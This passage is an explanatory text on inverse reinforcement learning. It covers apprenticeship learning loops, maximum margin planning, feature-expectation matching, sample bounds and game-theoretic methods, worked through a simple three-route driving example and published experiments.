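In the first step, the simulated policies must start from the same states as the demonstrator, in the same proportions, or some of the lead will reflect a better starting place rather than better behaviour. The recordings must also be long enough for the discount factor. Abbeel and Ng cut each trajectory off after a fixed number of steps, chosen so that the remainder is negligible. The first 30 steps carry about 96% of the total weight when γ is 0.9, but only 26% when γ is 0.99, in which case reaching 96% takes about 315 steps.

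### Choosing among three routes

Suppose a driver can take one of three routes to work, and an observer rates each for speed and safety. Route A is fast but dangerous, at (1, 0), route B is slow but safe, at (0, 1), and route C is rated (0.7, 0.7). The driver takes C. Each pair of numbers gives the feature totals for the whole route. In this example, a policy is a choice of route, and reinforcement learning means picking the route with the highest reward.

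Let the random first policy be A. The driver's lead over A is −0.3 times the weight on speed plus 0.7 times the weight on safety. The reward step maximizes this lead by setting the weight on speed to −1 and the weight on safety to 1, which penalizes speed. Under that reward, B scores 1, C scores 0 and A scores −1, so the policy step returns B instead of the driver's choice.

The reward step now compares the driver with two policies, A and B. The weights (−1, 1) still give the driver a lead of 1 over A but leave the driver 1 behind B, which counts as −2, so the total is −1. Weights of (1, 1) give a lead of 0.4 over each, for a total of 0.8, and no other weights give a higher total. The policy step then returns C.

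| Round | Policies found so far | Weights (speed, safety) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 2 | A, B | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | C |

A third round would change nothing, because the driver's lead over C is zero whatever the weights.

Weights of (−1, 1) explain why the driver didn't choose A, which is the only fact the observer had used. Under those weights the driver would have chosen B. The driver didn't, so B is a counterexample, and once it is added to the set, the next reward must also explain why the driver didn't choose B. *Apprenticeship* in this sense works by eliminating candidate rewards. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* explains that checking whether a reward fits a demonstrator means comparing the demonstrator's return with that of every other policy, and that most methods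 do this by running reinforcement learning. A single run finds the policy with the highest return under that reward, and if the demonstrator's return matches it, no other policy can do better.

The loop has recovered the driver's route but not the driver's weights. C is the best route whenever both weights are positive and neither is more than 7/3 times the other. A driver who cares twice as much about speed as safety would take C, and so would one with the opposite priorities. The observer would need to see the two drivers choose among other routes to tell them apart.

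### The experiment with sampled trajectories

Ng and Russell tried the loop on a continuous version of their 5 by 5 grid. The replication by Shaz-5 uses the same set-up. The agent's position is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and each action moves it 0.2 in one of the four compass directions, with some noise added. The true reward is 1 in the corner region where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Reaching the corner doesn't end the task, so the agent has to stay there. The features are two-dimensional bell-shaped curves spread over the square, which can only approximate the sharp edge of the rewarded region.

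Ng and Russell used 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps to evaluate each policy. The reward was usually reasonable after one iteration and settled after about 15. They then compared the policy that was optimal for the learned reward with the one that was optimal for the true reward. The two policies chose different actions in 3% to 10% of the square, but Ng and Russell found no significant difference in how much true reward the policies collected. Many of the disagreements were probably near-ties, like the choices on the diagonal of the original grid.

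This is a good result, but the problem was easy because the demonstrator was optimal, recordings were plentiful, and a two-dimensional task is simple enough to solve again for every candidate reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, though still an important first step. Running 15 iterations means solving 15 reinforcement learning problems to learn one reward.

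Adding up the leads is another weakness, because similar routes are counted separately. Suppose the observer begins with three routes that are all much like A, and then finds B. The reward step now effectively counts the lead over A three times, and its best weights are (3/7, 1), under which the driver's route only ties with B. If the policy step returns B again, the second copy of B changes the next weights to (1, 1), but the near-duplicates of A have added an extra round of reinforcement learning.

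Abbeel and Ng avoid this by maximising the smallest lead instead of the sum. Extra copies of A don't change the smallest lead, so the weights depend only on the rivals that are hardest to beat. They also limit the weights differently, requiring their squares to add up to at most 1. The reward step then becomes the same quadratic program that a support vector machine solves. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey, treats such methods as variations on a general loop that keeps every candidate policy in memory, with the methods differing mainly in how they score the demonstrator against those policies.

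### Maximum margin planning

Both of these reward steps treat a rival that differs from the demonstration in one small detail the same as one that differs completely. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) made the demonstration's required lead over a rival depend on how much the two differ. They were working on steering outdoor robots, which typically have one system that measures the terrain and another that plans the path with the lowest total cost across a map. Engineers usually translate the measurements into costs by hand, but Ratliff and his colleagues wanted to learn that translation from example paths.

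Ratliff and colleagues start with a loss L(y), which measures how far a path y departs from the demonstrated path. The simplest version counts the places that y visits and the demonstrator did not. They found that a smoothed version, which is lenient about places close to the demonstrated path, worked somewhat better. The weights must then satisfy

w · f(demonstration) ≥ w · f(y) + L(y) for every path y,

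where f gives the feature totals of a path. A path that strays a little has to score a little worse than the demonstration, and a path that strays a long way has to score much worse.

Any weights that put the demonstration strictly first could meet these conditions if they were scaled up far enough. Ratliff and colleagues therefore look for the smallest weights that meet them, measured by the sum of their squares. Demonstrations are rarely perfect, so they also allow violations at a price. For a single example, one version of the full problem is to minimise

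(λ/2)‖w‖² + max over y of [w · f(y) + L(y)] − w · f(demonstration).

The difference between the last two terms is the worst violation. It can't be negative, because the demonstration is one of the paths and has a loss of zero. The constant λ controls how strongly the objective penalises large weights relative to violations.

In the three-route example, suppose that A leaves the driver's route for 1 kilometre and B leaves it for 3, with those distances as the losses. The smallest weights that meet both conditions exactly are (6, 4), under which C scores 7, A scores 6 and B scores 4. This reward favours speed over safety only because B is the longer detour; the driver's choice gives no evidence for that preference. Swapping the two distances would change the weights to (4, 6). Scaling the margin puts the demonstrated route further ahead of very different routes, but it also lets the observer's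 measure of distance affect what the demonstrator seems to want.

### Planning with a bonus for straying

Even a modestly sized map has too many paths to write out a condition for each. Ratliff and colleagues need only the path that violates its condition most, and an ordinary planner can find it. They use loss-augmented planning, which temporarily adds the loss to the reward at every place off the demonstrated path and runs the planner on this altered map. This works because both the reward and the loss are sums over the steps of a path, which is the form that planners handle.

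If the planner returns the demonstrated path in spite of the bonus, every rival loses by at least the required margin. If it returns some other path, the weights move towards the features that the demonstration has more of and away from those that the other path has more of:

w ← w + α [f(demonstration) − f(planned path) − λw],

where α is the step size.

In the route example, the weights start at (1, 1), where the earlier loop finished. An ordinary planner already picks C with these weights. With the bonuses, A scores 1 + 1 = 2, B scores 1 + 3 = 4 and C still scores 1.4, so the planner returns B. With a step size of 1 and no penalty on the weights, the update adds (0.7, −0.3), giving (1.7, 0.7). The planner returns B again at the next step, then alternates between the two wrong routes, A and B. After 20 steps, the weights are exactly (6, 4).

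Unlike Ng and Russell's loop, this one doesn't store old policies. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so they still reflect earlier counterexamples. The method can also learn from several maps at once, with different starting points and destinations, as long as the same features describe them all. A robot can then plan on a map for which it has no demonstration. The method is also fast, because each update needs one run of a planner, and Ratliff and colleagues could therefore use A*, a fast search algorithm for shortest paths. A* requires every step to have a positive cost, so they set any weight with the wrong sign to zero.

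### What the route-planning tests taught

Ratliff and colleagues first tested their method on a satellite photograph, with features based on five classes of colour. They trained the planner on one example path drawn along a road, and it followed roads in a different part of the photograph. When they retrained it on one example that kept to the trees, it kept to the trees. The features and the map were the same both times, so the change in behaviour must have come from the demonstration.

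The second test used laser measurements from a helicopter flight, with features such as elevation, reflectance and local shape. On ground the method hadn't trained on, the learned path often matched the path the teacher wanted. Where it didn't, it still kept mostly to roads and avoided buildings and grass. The evidence is mainly a few pictures, so it shows that the method can work on real terrain, but not how often it fails.

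The comparisons with other methods are more informative. Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move from the surrounding terrain and the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths matched the examples poorly. Such a classifier is a form of behavioural cloning, so its errors can compound along a path. Ratliff and colleagues found it hard to design good features for the classifier, so a stronger one might have done better.

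They also asked a trainer to mark regions of low, medium and high cost by hand. The trainer knew how the planner worked, could revise the labels after seeing the results, and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The hand-labelled maps looked right, but the planner produced significantly worse paths with them than with the learned maps. A planner adds up costs over a whole path, so it matters how many metres of grass are as bad as one metre of rubble, and people are poor at judging such ratios by eye. Maximum margin planning learns the ratios from demonstrated paths. The behaviour a planner produces with a reward is therefore a better test of that reward than how plausible its map looks.

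The method still relies on demonstrations that are close to optimal. Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and lecture notes from the University of Toronto both give this as its main weakness. If the demonstrator takes a detour by mistake, the reward must still give the path with that detour a higher score than every alternative.

### When the reward keeps changing

Weights that swing back and forth can mean that the loop is discarding earlier counterexamples. Suppose the observer of the three routes compares the driver only with the latest policy. Starting from A, the reward step gives weights (−1, 1) and the policy step returns B. The next weights are (1, −1), and the policy step returns A again. The cycle repeats forever without reaching C. Keeping A in the set prevents this, and so would changing the weights in small steps, as maximum margin planning does.

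Some swinging is normal, though. In the 20 steps from (1, 1) to (6, 4), the worst violation falls from 2.6 to 2.02 and then 1.44, rises to 1.86, falls to 1.28 and rises to 1.70. Ratliff and colleagues warn that their objective often increases from one iteration to the next, because they choose the step sizes in advance. With a constant step size, they can guarantee only that the weights get close to the best ones. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the iteration number, the weights converge to the best ones, but more slowly. An observer should therefore look at the trend over many iterations, and keep the best weights found so far instead of the latest.

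### When reinforcement learning is at fault

A policy may behave badly because it is optimal for a bad reward or because it optimises a good reward poorly. The two cases look alike in a video of the robot, and changing the reward when the problem is poor optimisation can ruin a reward that was already right.

Suppose the three-route loop has reached (1, 1), but the reinforcement learning algorithm gets stuck and returns B, although C scores higher. The loop then adds B to the set a second time, as if it were a new counterexample. After two such failures, the reward step shifts the weights to (1, 3/7), where C only ties with A. After four, it shifts them to (1, −1), which penalises safety, so the policy step's mistakes have made a correct reward wrong. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) describes the same danger for methods that adjust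 the reward gradually, where an inexact solution to the policy problem can make the update point far from the right direction.

The observer can tell the two faults apart by scoring the demonstrations and the new policy under the current reward. An optimal policy can't score less than the demonstrator. If the new policy does, by more than sampling error can explain, reinforcement learning has failed, and the remedy is to train for longer or restart from the best earlier policy without changing the reward. In the example, C scores 1.4 and B scores 1, which is enough to identify the fault. If the new policy scores at least as much as the demonstrator but behaves differently, it is a counterexample and belongs in the set. The test assumes that the demonstrator could have earned the same score in the simulator. If the simulator's dynamics are different, the demonstrator's score may be impossible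 for any policy to match.

The policy step doesn't have to find an exactly optimal policy. Abbeel and Ng say that their method extends to approximate reinforcement learning without special difficulty, and *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) modifies their loop so that each policy is only within a set tolerance of optimal. *Structural Estimation* argues that solving the policy problem completely every time can be unnecessary. The observer can allow for a small, known error when comparing scores, but not for an algorithm that sometimes gets stuck without warning. Such an algorithm is worth testing first on a few hand-written rewards whose optimal policies are known.

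### When a feature is missing

In a variant of the example, C scores only (0.4, 0.4), and the driver takes it to avoid a toll on A and B that the observer hasn't recorded. The loop begins as before, with weights of (−1, 1) and a policy step that returns B. The next reward step gives (−1, −1). Under that reward, C scores −0.8 and the other two routes score −1, so the policy step returns C and the loop stops with a perfect match. These weights wrongly suggest that the driver prefers to be slow and in danger.

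Matching behaviour therefore does not prove that the features are adequate, and it helps to check the signs of the weights against common sense. If the observer requires both weights to be zero or more, the problem shows up in the loop. Once A and B are both in the set, the best weights are (0, 0), a degenerate reward, because no sensible trade-off between speed and safety makes C the best route. If avoiding the toll is added as a third feature, with the same limit on the weights, the first reward step gives (0, 1, 1) and the policy step right after it returns C.

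In a larger problem, the usual sign of missing features is that the demonstrator scores lower than some policy whatever the weights. These counterexamples are the best guide to what is missing. If the planner keeps cutting across a field that the demonstrator goes around, the observer should look for something about that field that the features leave out, such as mud or a fence.

In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) automated part of this search. Their method, MMPBoost, extends maximum margin planning by training simple classifiers or regression models to construct new features, which it adds to the reward. They applied it to outdoor navigation and legged robots. Such a method can combine existing measurements in new ways, for example by recognising mud from colour and slope together, but it can't recover the toll if nothing in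 the data varies with the toll.

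## Deciding when to stop: matching the demonstrator's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng's version of the loop replaces the observer's judgement with a definite stopping rule. Each round measures the distance between the learner's feature totals and the demonstrator's, and the loop stops once that distance is at most ε, a tolerance the observer chose in advance. The reward may still be wrong at that point, but the learner will perform nearly as well as the demonstrator.

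### Why matching the totals is enough

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the discounted totals of the features it collects on average. In the corridor, with one feature per square and γ at 0.5, they are the discounted visits to each square. A walker who starts in square 1 and always goes right has feature expectations of (1, 0.5, 0.5). One who always goes left never leaves square 1 and has (2, 0, 0).

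Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value for any weights, even if they choose different actions.

Totals that nearly match are almost as good. Suppose that the straight-line distance between μ(π) and the demonstrator's totals μ_E is at most ε. Then, for any weights w of length at most 1,

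|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second needs a limit on the weights, because doubling them would double any loss. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the length of w is also at most 1.

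The observer can therefore guarantee the learner's performance under an unknown reward, but the guarantee has to cover the least favourable weights. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that under Abbeel and Ng's limit on the weights, the least favourable choice puts all the weight on the feature with the largest gap. The loss can't exceed that gap, which is never larger than the distance and often smaller. If each of two features is off by 0.2, the distance is 0.28, but the learner loses at most 0.2.

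### Two ways to choose the next reward

Abbeel and Ng's first reward step looks for the weights that give the demonstrator the largest possible lead, t, over every policy found so far:

maximise t subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μⱼ + t for every policy j in the set, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

If t is at most ε, the loop stops. Otherwise the policy step follows as before.

This is the quadratic program that a support vector machine solves. The demonstrator's totals have the label +1, and the totals of every other policy have the label −1. The machine finds the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest gap, and w is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. An approximate solver can be enough, and *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* uses one in its classical version of the loop.

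The lead t works as a stopping rule because it is also a distance. Suppose the learner picks one of its policies at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The feature expectations of this mix are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, and t is the distance from the demonstrator to the nearest mix. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, derive this from the minimax theorem of game theory. The weights under which a mix falls furthest short of the demonstrator point straight from the mix to the demonstrator, and the shortfall under those weights is the distance between them.

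The second reward step, the projection method, doesn't need a solver. It tracks a single mix, with totals μ̄, which begins as the first policy.

1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄, and stop if its length is at most ε.
2. Find an optimal policy for w and compute its totals, μ_new.
3. Move μ̄ along the straight line towards μ_new, to the point nearest μ_E.

The fraction of the way that μ̄ moves is

α = (μ_new − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖²,

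and this is also the new policy's share of the mix.

The three routes are rated (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.7, 0.7) for C, the driver's choice. The projection method applies to them as follows.

| Round | Mix so far | Totals of the mix | Distance to the driver | Weights (speed, safety) | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) | 0.76 | (−0.3, 0.7) | B |
| 2 | half A, half B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.28 | (0.2, 0.2) | C |
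| 3 | C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | (0, 0) | none needed |

In the first round, B scores 0.7, C scores 0.28 and A scores −0.3, so the policy step returns B. The point nearest the driver on the line from A to B is halfway along it. In the second round, C scores 0.28 and A and B each score 0.2, and moving all the way to C reduces the distance to zero. The quadratic program gives the same three distances here. In larger problems it can reweight all the earlier policies in every round, whereas the projection method only blends the newest one into the existing mix.

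The weights in the last row are zero, which is a degenerate reward. Under the projection method, w is the remaining difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature totals, so it shrinks towards zero as the match improves. An observer who wants a reward for later use should not simply keep the last set of weights.

### A set of policies instead of one

With a tolerance of 0.3, the loop would have stopped at the second row, before finding C. It would have returned policies A and B, neither of which the driver chose.

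The guarantee still holds for that pair in the sense that, for any permitted weights, at least one policy in the set earns at least the demonstrator's reward minus ε. If any weights had put the demonstrator more than ε ahead of every policy, the reward step would have found them and the loop would have continued. But which policy is good enough depends on the true weights. A is good enough for a driver who cares only about speed, and B for one who cares only about safety.

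One of the two ways Abbeel and Ng suggest using the set is to have a person watch the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. With k features, the person needs to watch at most k + 1 policies, because some mix of that many comes as close to the demonstrator's feature totals as any mix of the whole set. This works when good behaviour is easy to recognise, but someone watching a few minutes of driving may not notice that a policy crashes once a day.

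The other way is to run the mix of policies that comes nearest to the demonstrator. Under the first method, finding this mix means solving one more quadratic program. Nobody has to judge the policies, but the guarantee applies only to the average over many runs. With an even mix of A and B, the driver loses at most 0.2 in expected reward, but the learner takes the dangerous road on half of mornings on average.

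A mix is also awkward to describe, since the same state can lead to different actions depending on a draw made at the start. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) show in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* how to convert any mix into a single stationary policy, whose choice depends only on the current state. They count the discounted number of times each policy in the mix takes each action in each state, then average these counts, weighting each policy by its share of the mix. In each state, the new policy chooses each action in proportion to its averaged count.

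Suppose the learner in the corridor starts in square 1 with γ at 0.5, and always goes right on half its runs and always left on the other half. From square 1, the first policy goes right once, and the second goes left a discounted total of 2 times. Averaged over the runs, these counts are 0.5 and 1, so the equivalent single policy goes right from square 1 with probability 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. It always goes right in squares 2 and 3, and its feature expectations are (1.5, 0.25, 0.25), the same as the mix's. The single policy is simpler than the mix and has the same expected reward, but the observer must be able to compute the counts to find it.

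### How many rounds it takes

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem states that both versions of the loop stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)),

provided that each feature lies between 0 and 1. The proof shows that every round brings the learner closer. If the current distance is d, the next one is at most d multiplied by √(k / (k + (1 − γ)²d²)), which is always less than 1. The reduction is guaranteed because an optimal policy for w = μ_E − μ̄ lies at least as far in that direction as the demonstrator does, so the line towards it must pass nearer to the demonstrator than μ̄ is.

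But the guaranteed reduction is tiny. For k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proof allows for about 1.15 million rounds, each of which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds in their driving experiments.

Zahavy and colleagues explain that the projection method is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a solid shape with flat faces. Here the shape is formed by the feature expectations of all possible mixes of policies, and every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A grid of 25 squares with four actions has more than 10¹⁵ deterministic policies, too many to list, but reinforcement learning finds the point of the shape furthest in a given direction without listing them. The projection method then moves towards that point. The standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe removes the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound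 and lowers the bound for the example to about 400,000 rounds.

Early policies still stay in the mix long after they have stopped being useful, so Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which take weight off the policy that is holding the mix back most. With these steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), so each halving of the distance adds about the same number of rounds, whereas under the Frank–Wolfe bound each halving quadruples the total. Away steps converged faster in their tests on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator. The theoretical rate depends on a measure of the shape's geometry that they could not yet bound from the MDP itself, so an observer can't use the rate to predict how long a new problem will take.

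Errors in the demonstrator's totals can also upset the stopping rule, because an estimate from few recordings may be a point that no policy can reach. Suppose the observer measures the driver's route as (0.75, 0.75) instead of (0.7, 0.7). The nearest achievable totals are still those of C, at a distance of 0.07, so a loop with a tolerance of 0.05 should never stop. The projection formula hides this problem. In the second round it gives α = 1.25, which moves μ̄ past C to exactly (0.75, 0.75), and the distance falls to zero, but only by using a mix with 125% of C and −25% of the old one. Zahavy and colleagues say that α must be kept between 0 and 1. The distance then levels off at 0.07. When it levels off above ε, that is a reason to collect more demonstrations or accept a larger tolerance rather than run more rounds.

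### How many demonstrations it takes

The second theorem covers this error. To be sure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the learner's reward falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than ε, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

trajectories. For k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 200,000 × ln 400, or about 1.2 million.

If the reward is at most 1 per step, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so an ε of 0.1 is 1% of the largest possible total. The bound depends on γ and ε only through this percentage. If the observer accepts a shortfall of 10% instead, the number of trajectories required falls by a factor of 100, to about 12,000, which is still far more than most people could record.

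The proof is conservative in three ways. It uses only the range of each feature's total, so it allows for totals that jump between the two extremes from one trajectory to the next. It requires every feature to be accurate at once, in this example to within 0.16% of its range. It also covers the worst possible weights, even if the demonstrations already make those weights implausible.

Brown and Niekum measured the effect of this caution on 200 random grids of 9 by 9 squares, using policies from the projection method. They first computed a later, tighter version of the bound, which guaranteed a loss of no more than 142.59 after one demonstration and 47.53 after nine. Neither figure is informative, because no policy in those grids can lose more than 10. Their own method samples many rewards that would explain the demonstrations and computes the policy's loss under each. It gave a limit of 0.94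 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and the true loss was within the limit in 98% of the trials. The first bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The comparison isn't quite even, because Brown and Niekum's limit covers only 95% of the plausible rewards and their method relies on a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose the state from which each demonstration starts, as well as how many to collect. For every state and action, their method tracks the probability that switching to that action would gain nothing, gain less than ε(1 − γ), or gain more. The learner then chooses the starting state whose demonstration is expected to reveal most about these probabilities. If the learner's policy probably loses less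 than ε(1 − γ) at every step, its total loss is probably below ε, and the learner can stop collecting demonstrations.

An earlier method collected demonstrations wherever the demonstrator's next action was hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues show that this method can get stuck forever on a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All the actions there are equally good, so the demonstrator's choices stay unpredictable but contain no information. Their own guarantee allows for demonstrators who make mistakes, but it assumes that the observer knows how often they make them. So far, they have developed their method only for finite sets of states and actions.

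### The grid and the five driving styles

In the comparison described earlier, Abbeel and Ng divided each 128 by 128 grid into 64 square regions with one feature each. Each region had a one in ten chance of carrying a reward, and γ was 0.99. When the algorithm was given the demonstrator's exact totals, the two reward steps converged at similar speeds over 30 rounds, though the projection method was slightly faster.

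Abbeel and Ng then estimated the totals from recordings and compared the loop with cell-by-cell copying and two other ways of imitating the demonstrator directly. These two learned a single rule for each region of 256 cells. One chose each action as often as the demonstrator did there, and the other always chose the demonstrator's most common action. Both did better than copying at first because they generalised across a region, but they were too coarse ever to reach the demonstrator's performance. The loop needed only a few trajectories, far fewer than any of the three direct methods, and fewer still when they specified which regions carried rewards, but not how much.

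For 64 features and a shortfall of 5% of the largest possible total, the theorem requires about 400,000 trajectories, so the experiment is good evidence that the bound is loose. However, the result makes the loop look better than it would in practice, because Abbeel and Ng scored it by the best policy in its set under the true reward, which a real observer doesn't know.

The driving experiment had no true reward. One of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The loop ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

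| Style | Time in collision, demonstration | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

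Abbeel and Ng judged that the learned policy reproduced the style in every case. Most of the other totals were also close. The nice driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, and the learned policy spent 60.4%. The weakest match was in the nasty style, where the demonstrator spent 46.7% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy only 32.0%. With 15 features and a shortfall of 10%, the second theorem would require about 19,000 recordings, but the experiment used only one for each style. The theorem doesn't account for the many separate encounters with other cars in a single long drive.

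The weights mostly make sense, as the signs in the last column show, but Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward. The middle-lane driver never entered the left or right lane, yet the learned reward penalises the right lane nearly twice as heavily as the left (−0.51 against −0.28). Nothing in that driver's lane choices supports the difference. In each round, the algorithm chooses weights to separate the demonstrator from the policies found so far, so different early policies could have produced different weights.

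### When the distance is misleading

A small distance guarantees good performance, but a larger one doesn't always mean worse performance. Brown and Niekum recorded one simulated drive that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They then ranked three policies by the largest gap between each policy's feature totals and the recording's.

The policy that stayed on the road and ignored other cars had the smallest gap, 1.93, although it averaged 13.65 collisions. A policy that aimed at other cars came second, with a gap of 4.11 and 42.75 collisions. A safe policy with no collisions had the largest gap, 5.51, because it preferred the right lane. A car is always in some lane but is in a collision for only a few moments, so a harmless lane preference changed the totals more than dozens of collisions did.

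The ranking doesn't contradict the theorem, because the safe policy would be the worst of the three under some permitted weights. But it does mean that an observer who stops early, with a moderate distance remaining, should check the gap in each feature separately. If collisions clearly matter more than lanes, the observer can also scale down the lane features before starting. This assumes that the lane features' true weights are small, and it makes the gap in collisions a larger share of the distance.

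### Doing better than the demonstrator

The Cauchy–Schwarz step limits the difference in both directions, so a learner that matches a poor demonstrator will be equally poor. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire remove the upper limit by assuming the observer knows whether each feature is good or bad. They define the features so that more is always better, so the true weights can't be negative, and they scale the weights to add up to 1.

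They then treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a mix of policies and an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner do worst against the demonstrator. The opponent will put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the demonstrator is smallest, so the learner's best strategy is to make its smallest lead as large as possible. With this strategy, the smallest lead is never below zero, because the learner can always match the demonstrator on every feature.

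Suppose a driver takes route A on half of all mornings and route B on the other half, averaging 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety. Starting from A, the projection method finds B, mixes the two equally and stops, having matched the driver's averages exactly. In Syed and Schapire's game, the learner instead chooses route C, which exceeds the driver's averages by 0.2 on both features and is therefore better under any weights they allow.

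Their algorithm solves the game by adjusting the weights on the features. It starts with equal weights and finds an optimal policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did badly compared with the demonstrator, and repeats. The final result mixes the policies from all the rounds in equal shares. With k features, the number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which matters mainly when there are many features. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formulas in the two papers give about 0.9 million rounds against Abbeel and Ng's 1.15 million for 10 features, and 1.7 million against 8.6 million for 64 features.

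Syed and Schapire used a driving simulator with a demonstrator who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The projection method copied this behaviour, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Their own algorithm drove at medium speed and did neither. From a fast demonstrator who was indifferent to collisions, it learned to drive just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second instead of 1.1. The algorithm also works without a demonstrator if the demonstrator's totals are set to zero, and it again drove at medium speed without accidents.

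The improvement comes from the observer's knowledge of the features, not from the demonstrations. The algorithm could not learn Abbeel and Ng's nasty driving style this way, because it would treat the collisions as incompetence. That is correct when the driver is simply bad, but it prevents a researcher from reproducing the style on purpose. If the observer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the observer does this for every feature, the algorithm can't outperform the demonstrator on all of them, so it goes back to imitating.

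### Solving it in one step

Syed, Bowling and Schapire found that the same game doesn't need a loop at all if the observer has a table of the dynamics. Their linear program has one unknown for each state and action, the discounted number of times that the learner takes that action there. Two kinds of constraint apply:

- The visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the arrivals from other states and from itself. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy this are the visit counts of some stationary policy.
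- The learner's total for each feature must exceed the demonstrator's by at least B.

The program maximises B. The same division of counts that turns a mix into a single policy then gives a stationary policy, without separate reinforcement learning or a set of policies to choose from.

On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions, the linear program took 80 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the demonstrator's. The fastest version of the game-playing loop took 308 seconds. With 2,304 regions on a 48 by 48 grid, the times were 11 seconds and 1,128 seconds. The demonstrators in these tests were optimal. In a second test, Syed and colleagues used three demonstrators who were each optimal for one feature and mediocre for the other two, and scored the learned policies under 10,000 random sets of weights.

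| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's average value | Linear program | Game-playing loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods beat every demonstrator, but the loop beat them by a wider margin. The fast demonstrator already drives at top speed, so no policy can be faster and B can't rise above zero. Any policy that is equally fast and no worse on the other features is therefore an optimal solution to the linear program, even if another such policy has fewer collisions. The linear program is the better choice when the demonstrator is good and the state space is small enough to list. If the demonstrator is probably far from optimal, Syed and colleagues recommend the loop.

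## Handling demonstrators who make mistakes

Most of the methods so far look for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour optimal, and after a few mistakes there may be no useful reward that does. Suppose the driver with three routes to work takes C on eight mornings out of ten, and A and B on one morning each. If all three choices were optimal, the routes would have the same score. A, at (1, 0), and B, at (0, 1), score the same only if speed and safety have equal weights, but C, at (0.7, 0.7), then scores 1.4 times as much as either. So only the zero reward makes all three choices optimal.

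Maximum margin planning can avoid this problem because it penalises violations instead of forbidding them. With a loss of 1 for any route other than the one the driver took that morning, and a very small λ, it gives weights of (2.5, 2.5), which correctly rank C first. But it would give the same weights whether the driver took C on 60% of mornings or on 99%, with the rest split evenly between A and B. If C's share fell below half, it would give weights of zero. Abbeel and Ng's projection method would copy the driver's mix of routes, including the mistakes, and end with weights of zero, as it does for any exact match.

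In the extended abstract *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey argue that margin-based methods have trouble when no single policy is much better than all the others, which they say is often the result of noise. Rawat and Rust add that features inevitably miss some of what the demonstrator cared about, so even a driver who makes no mistakes can look inconsistent.

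### Making better choices more probable

The remedy is to assume that better choices are more probable, but not certain. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a probability for every trajectory. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z,

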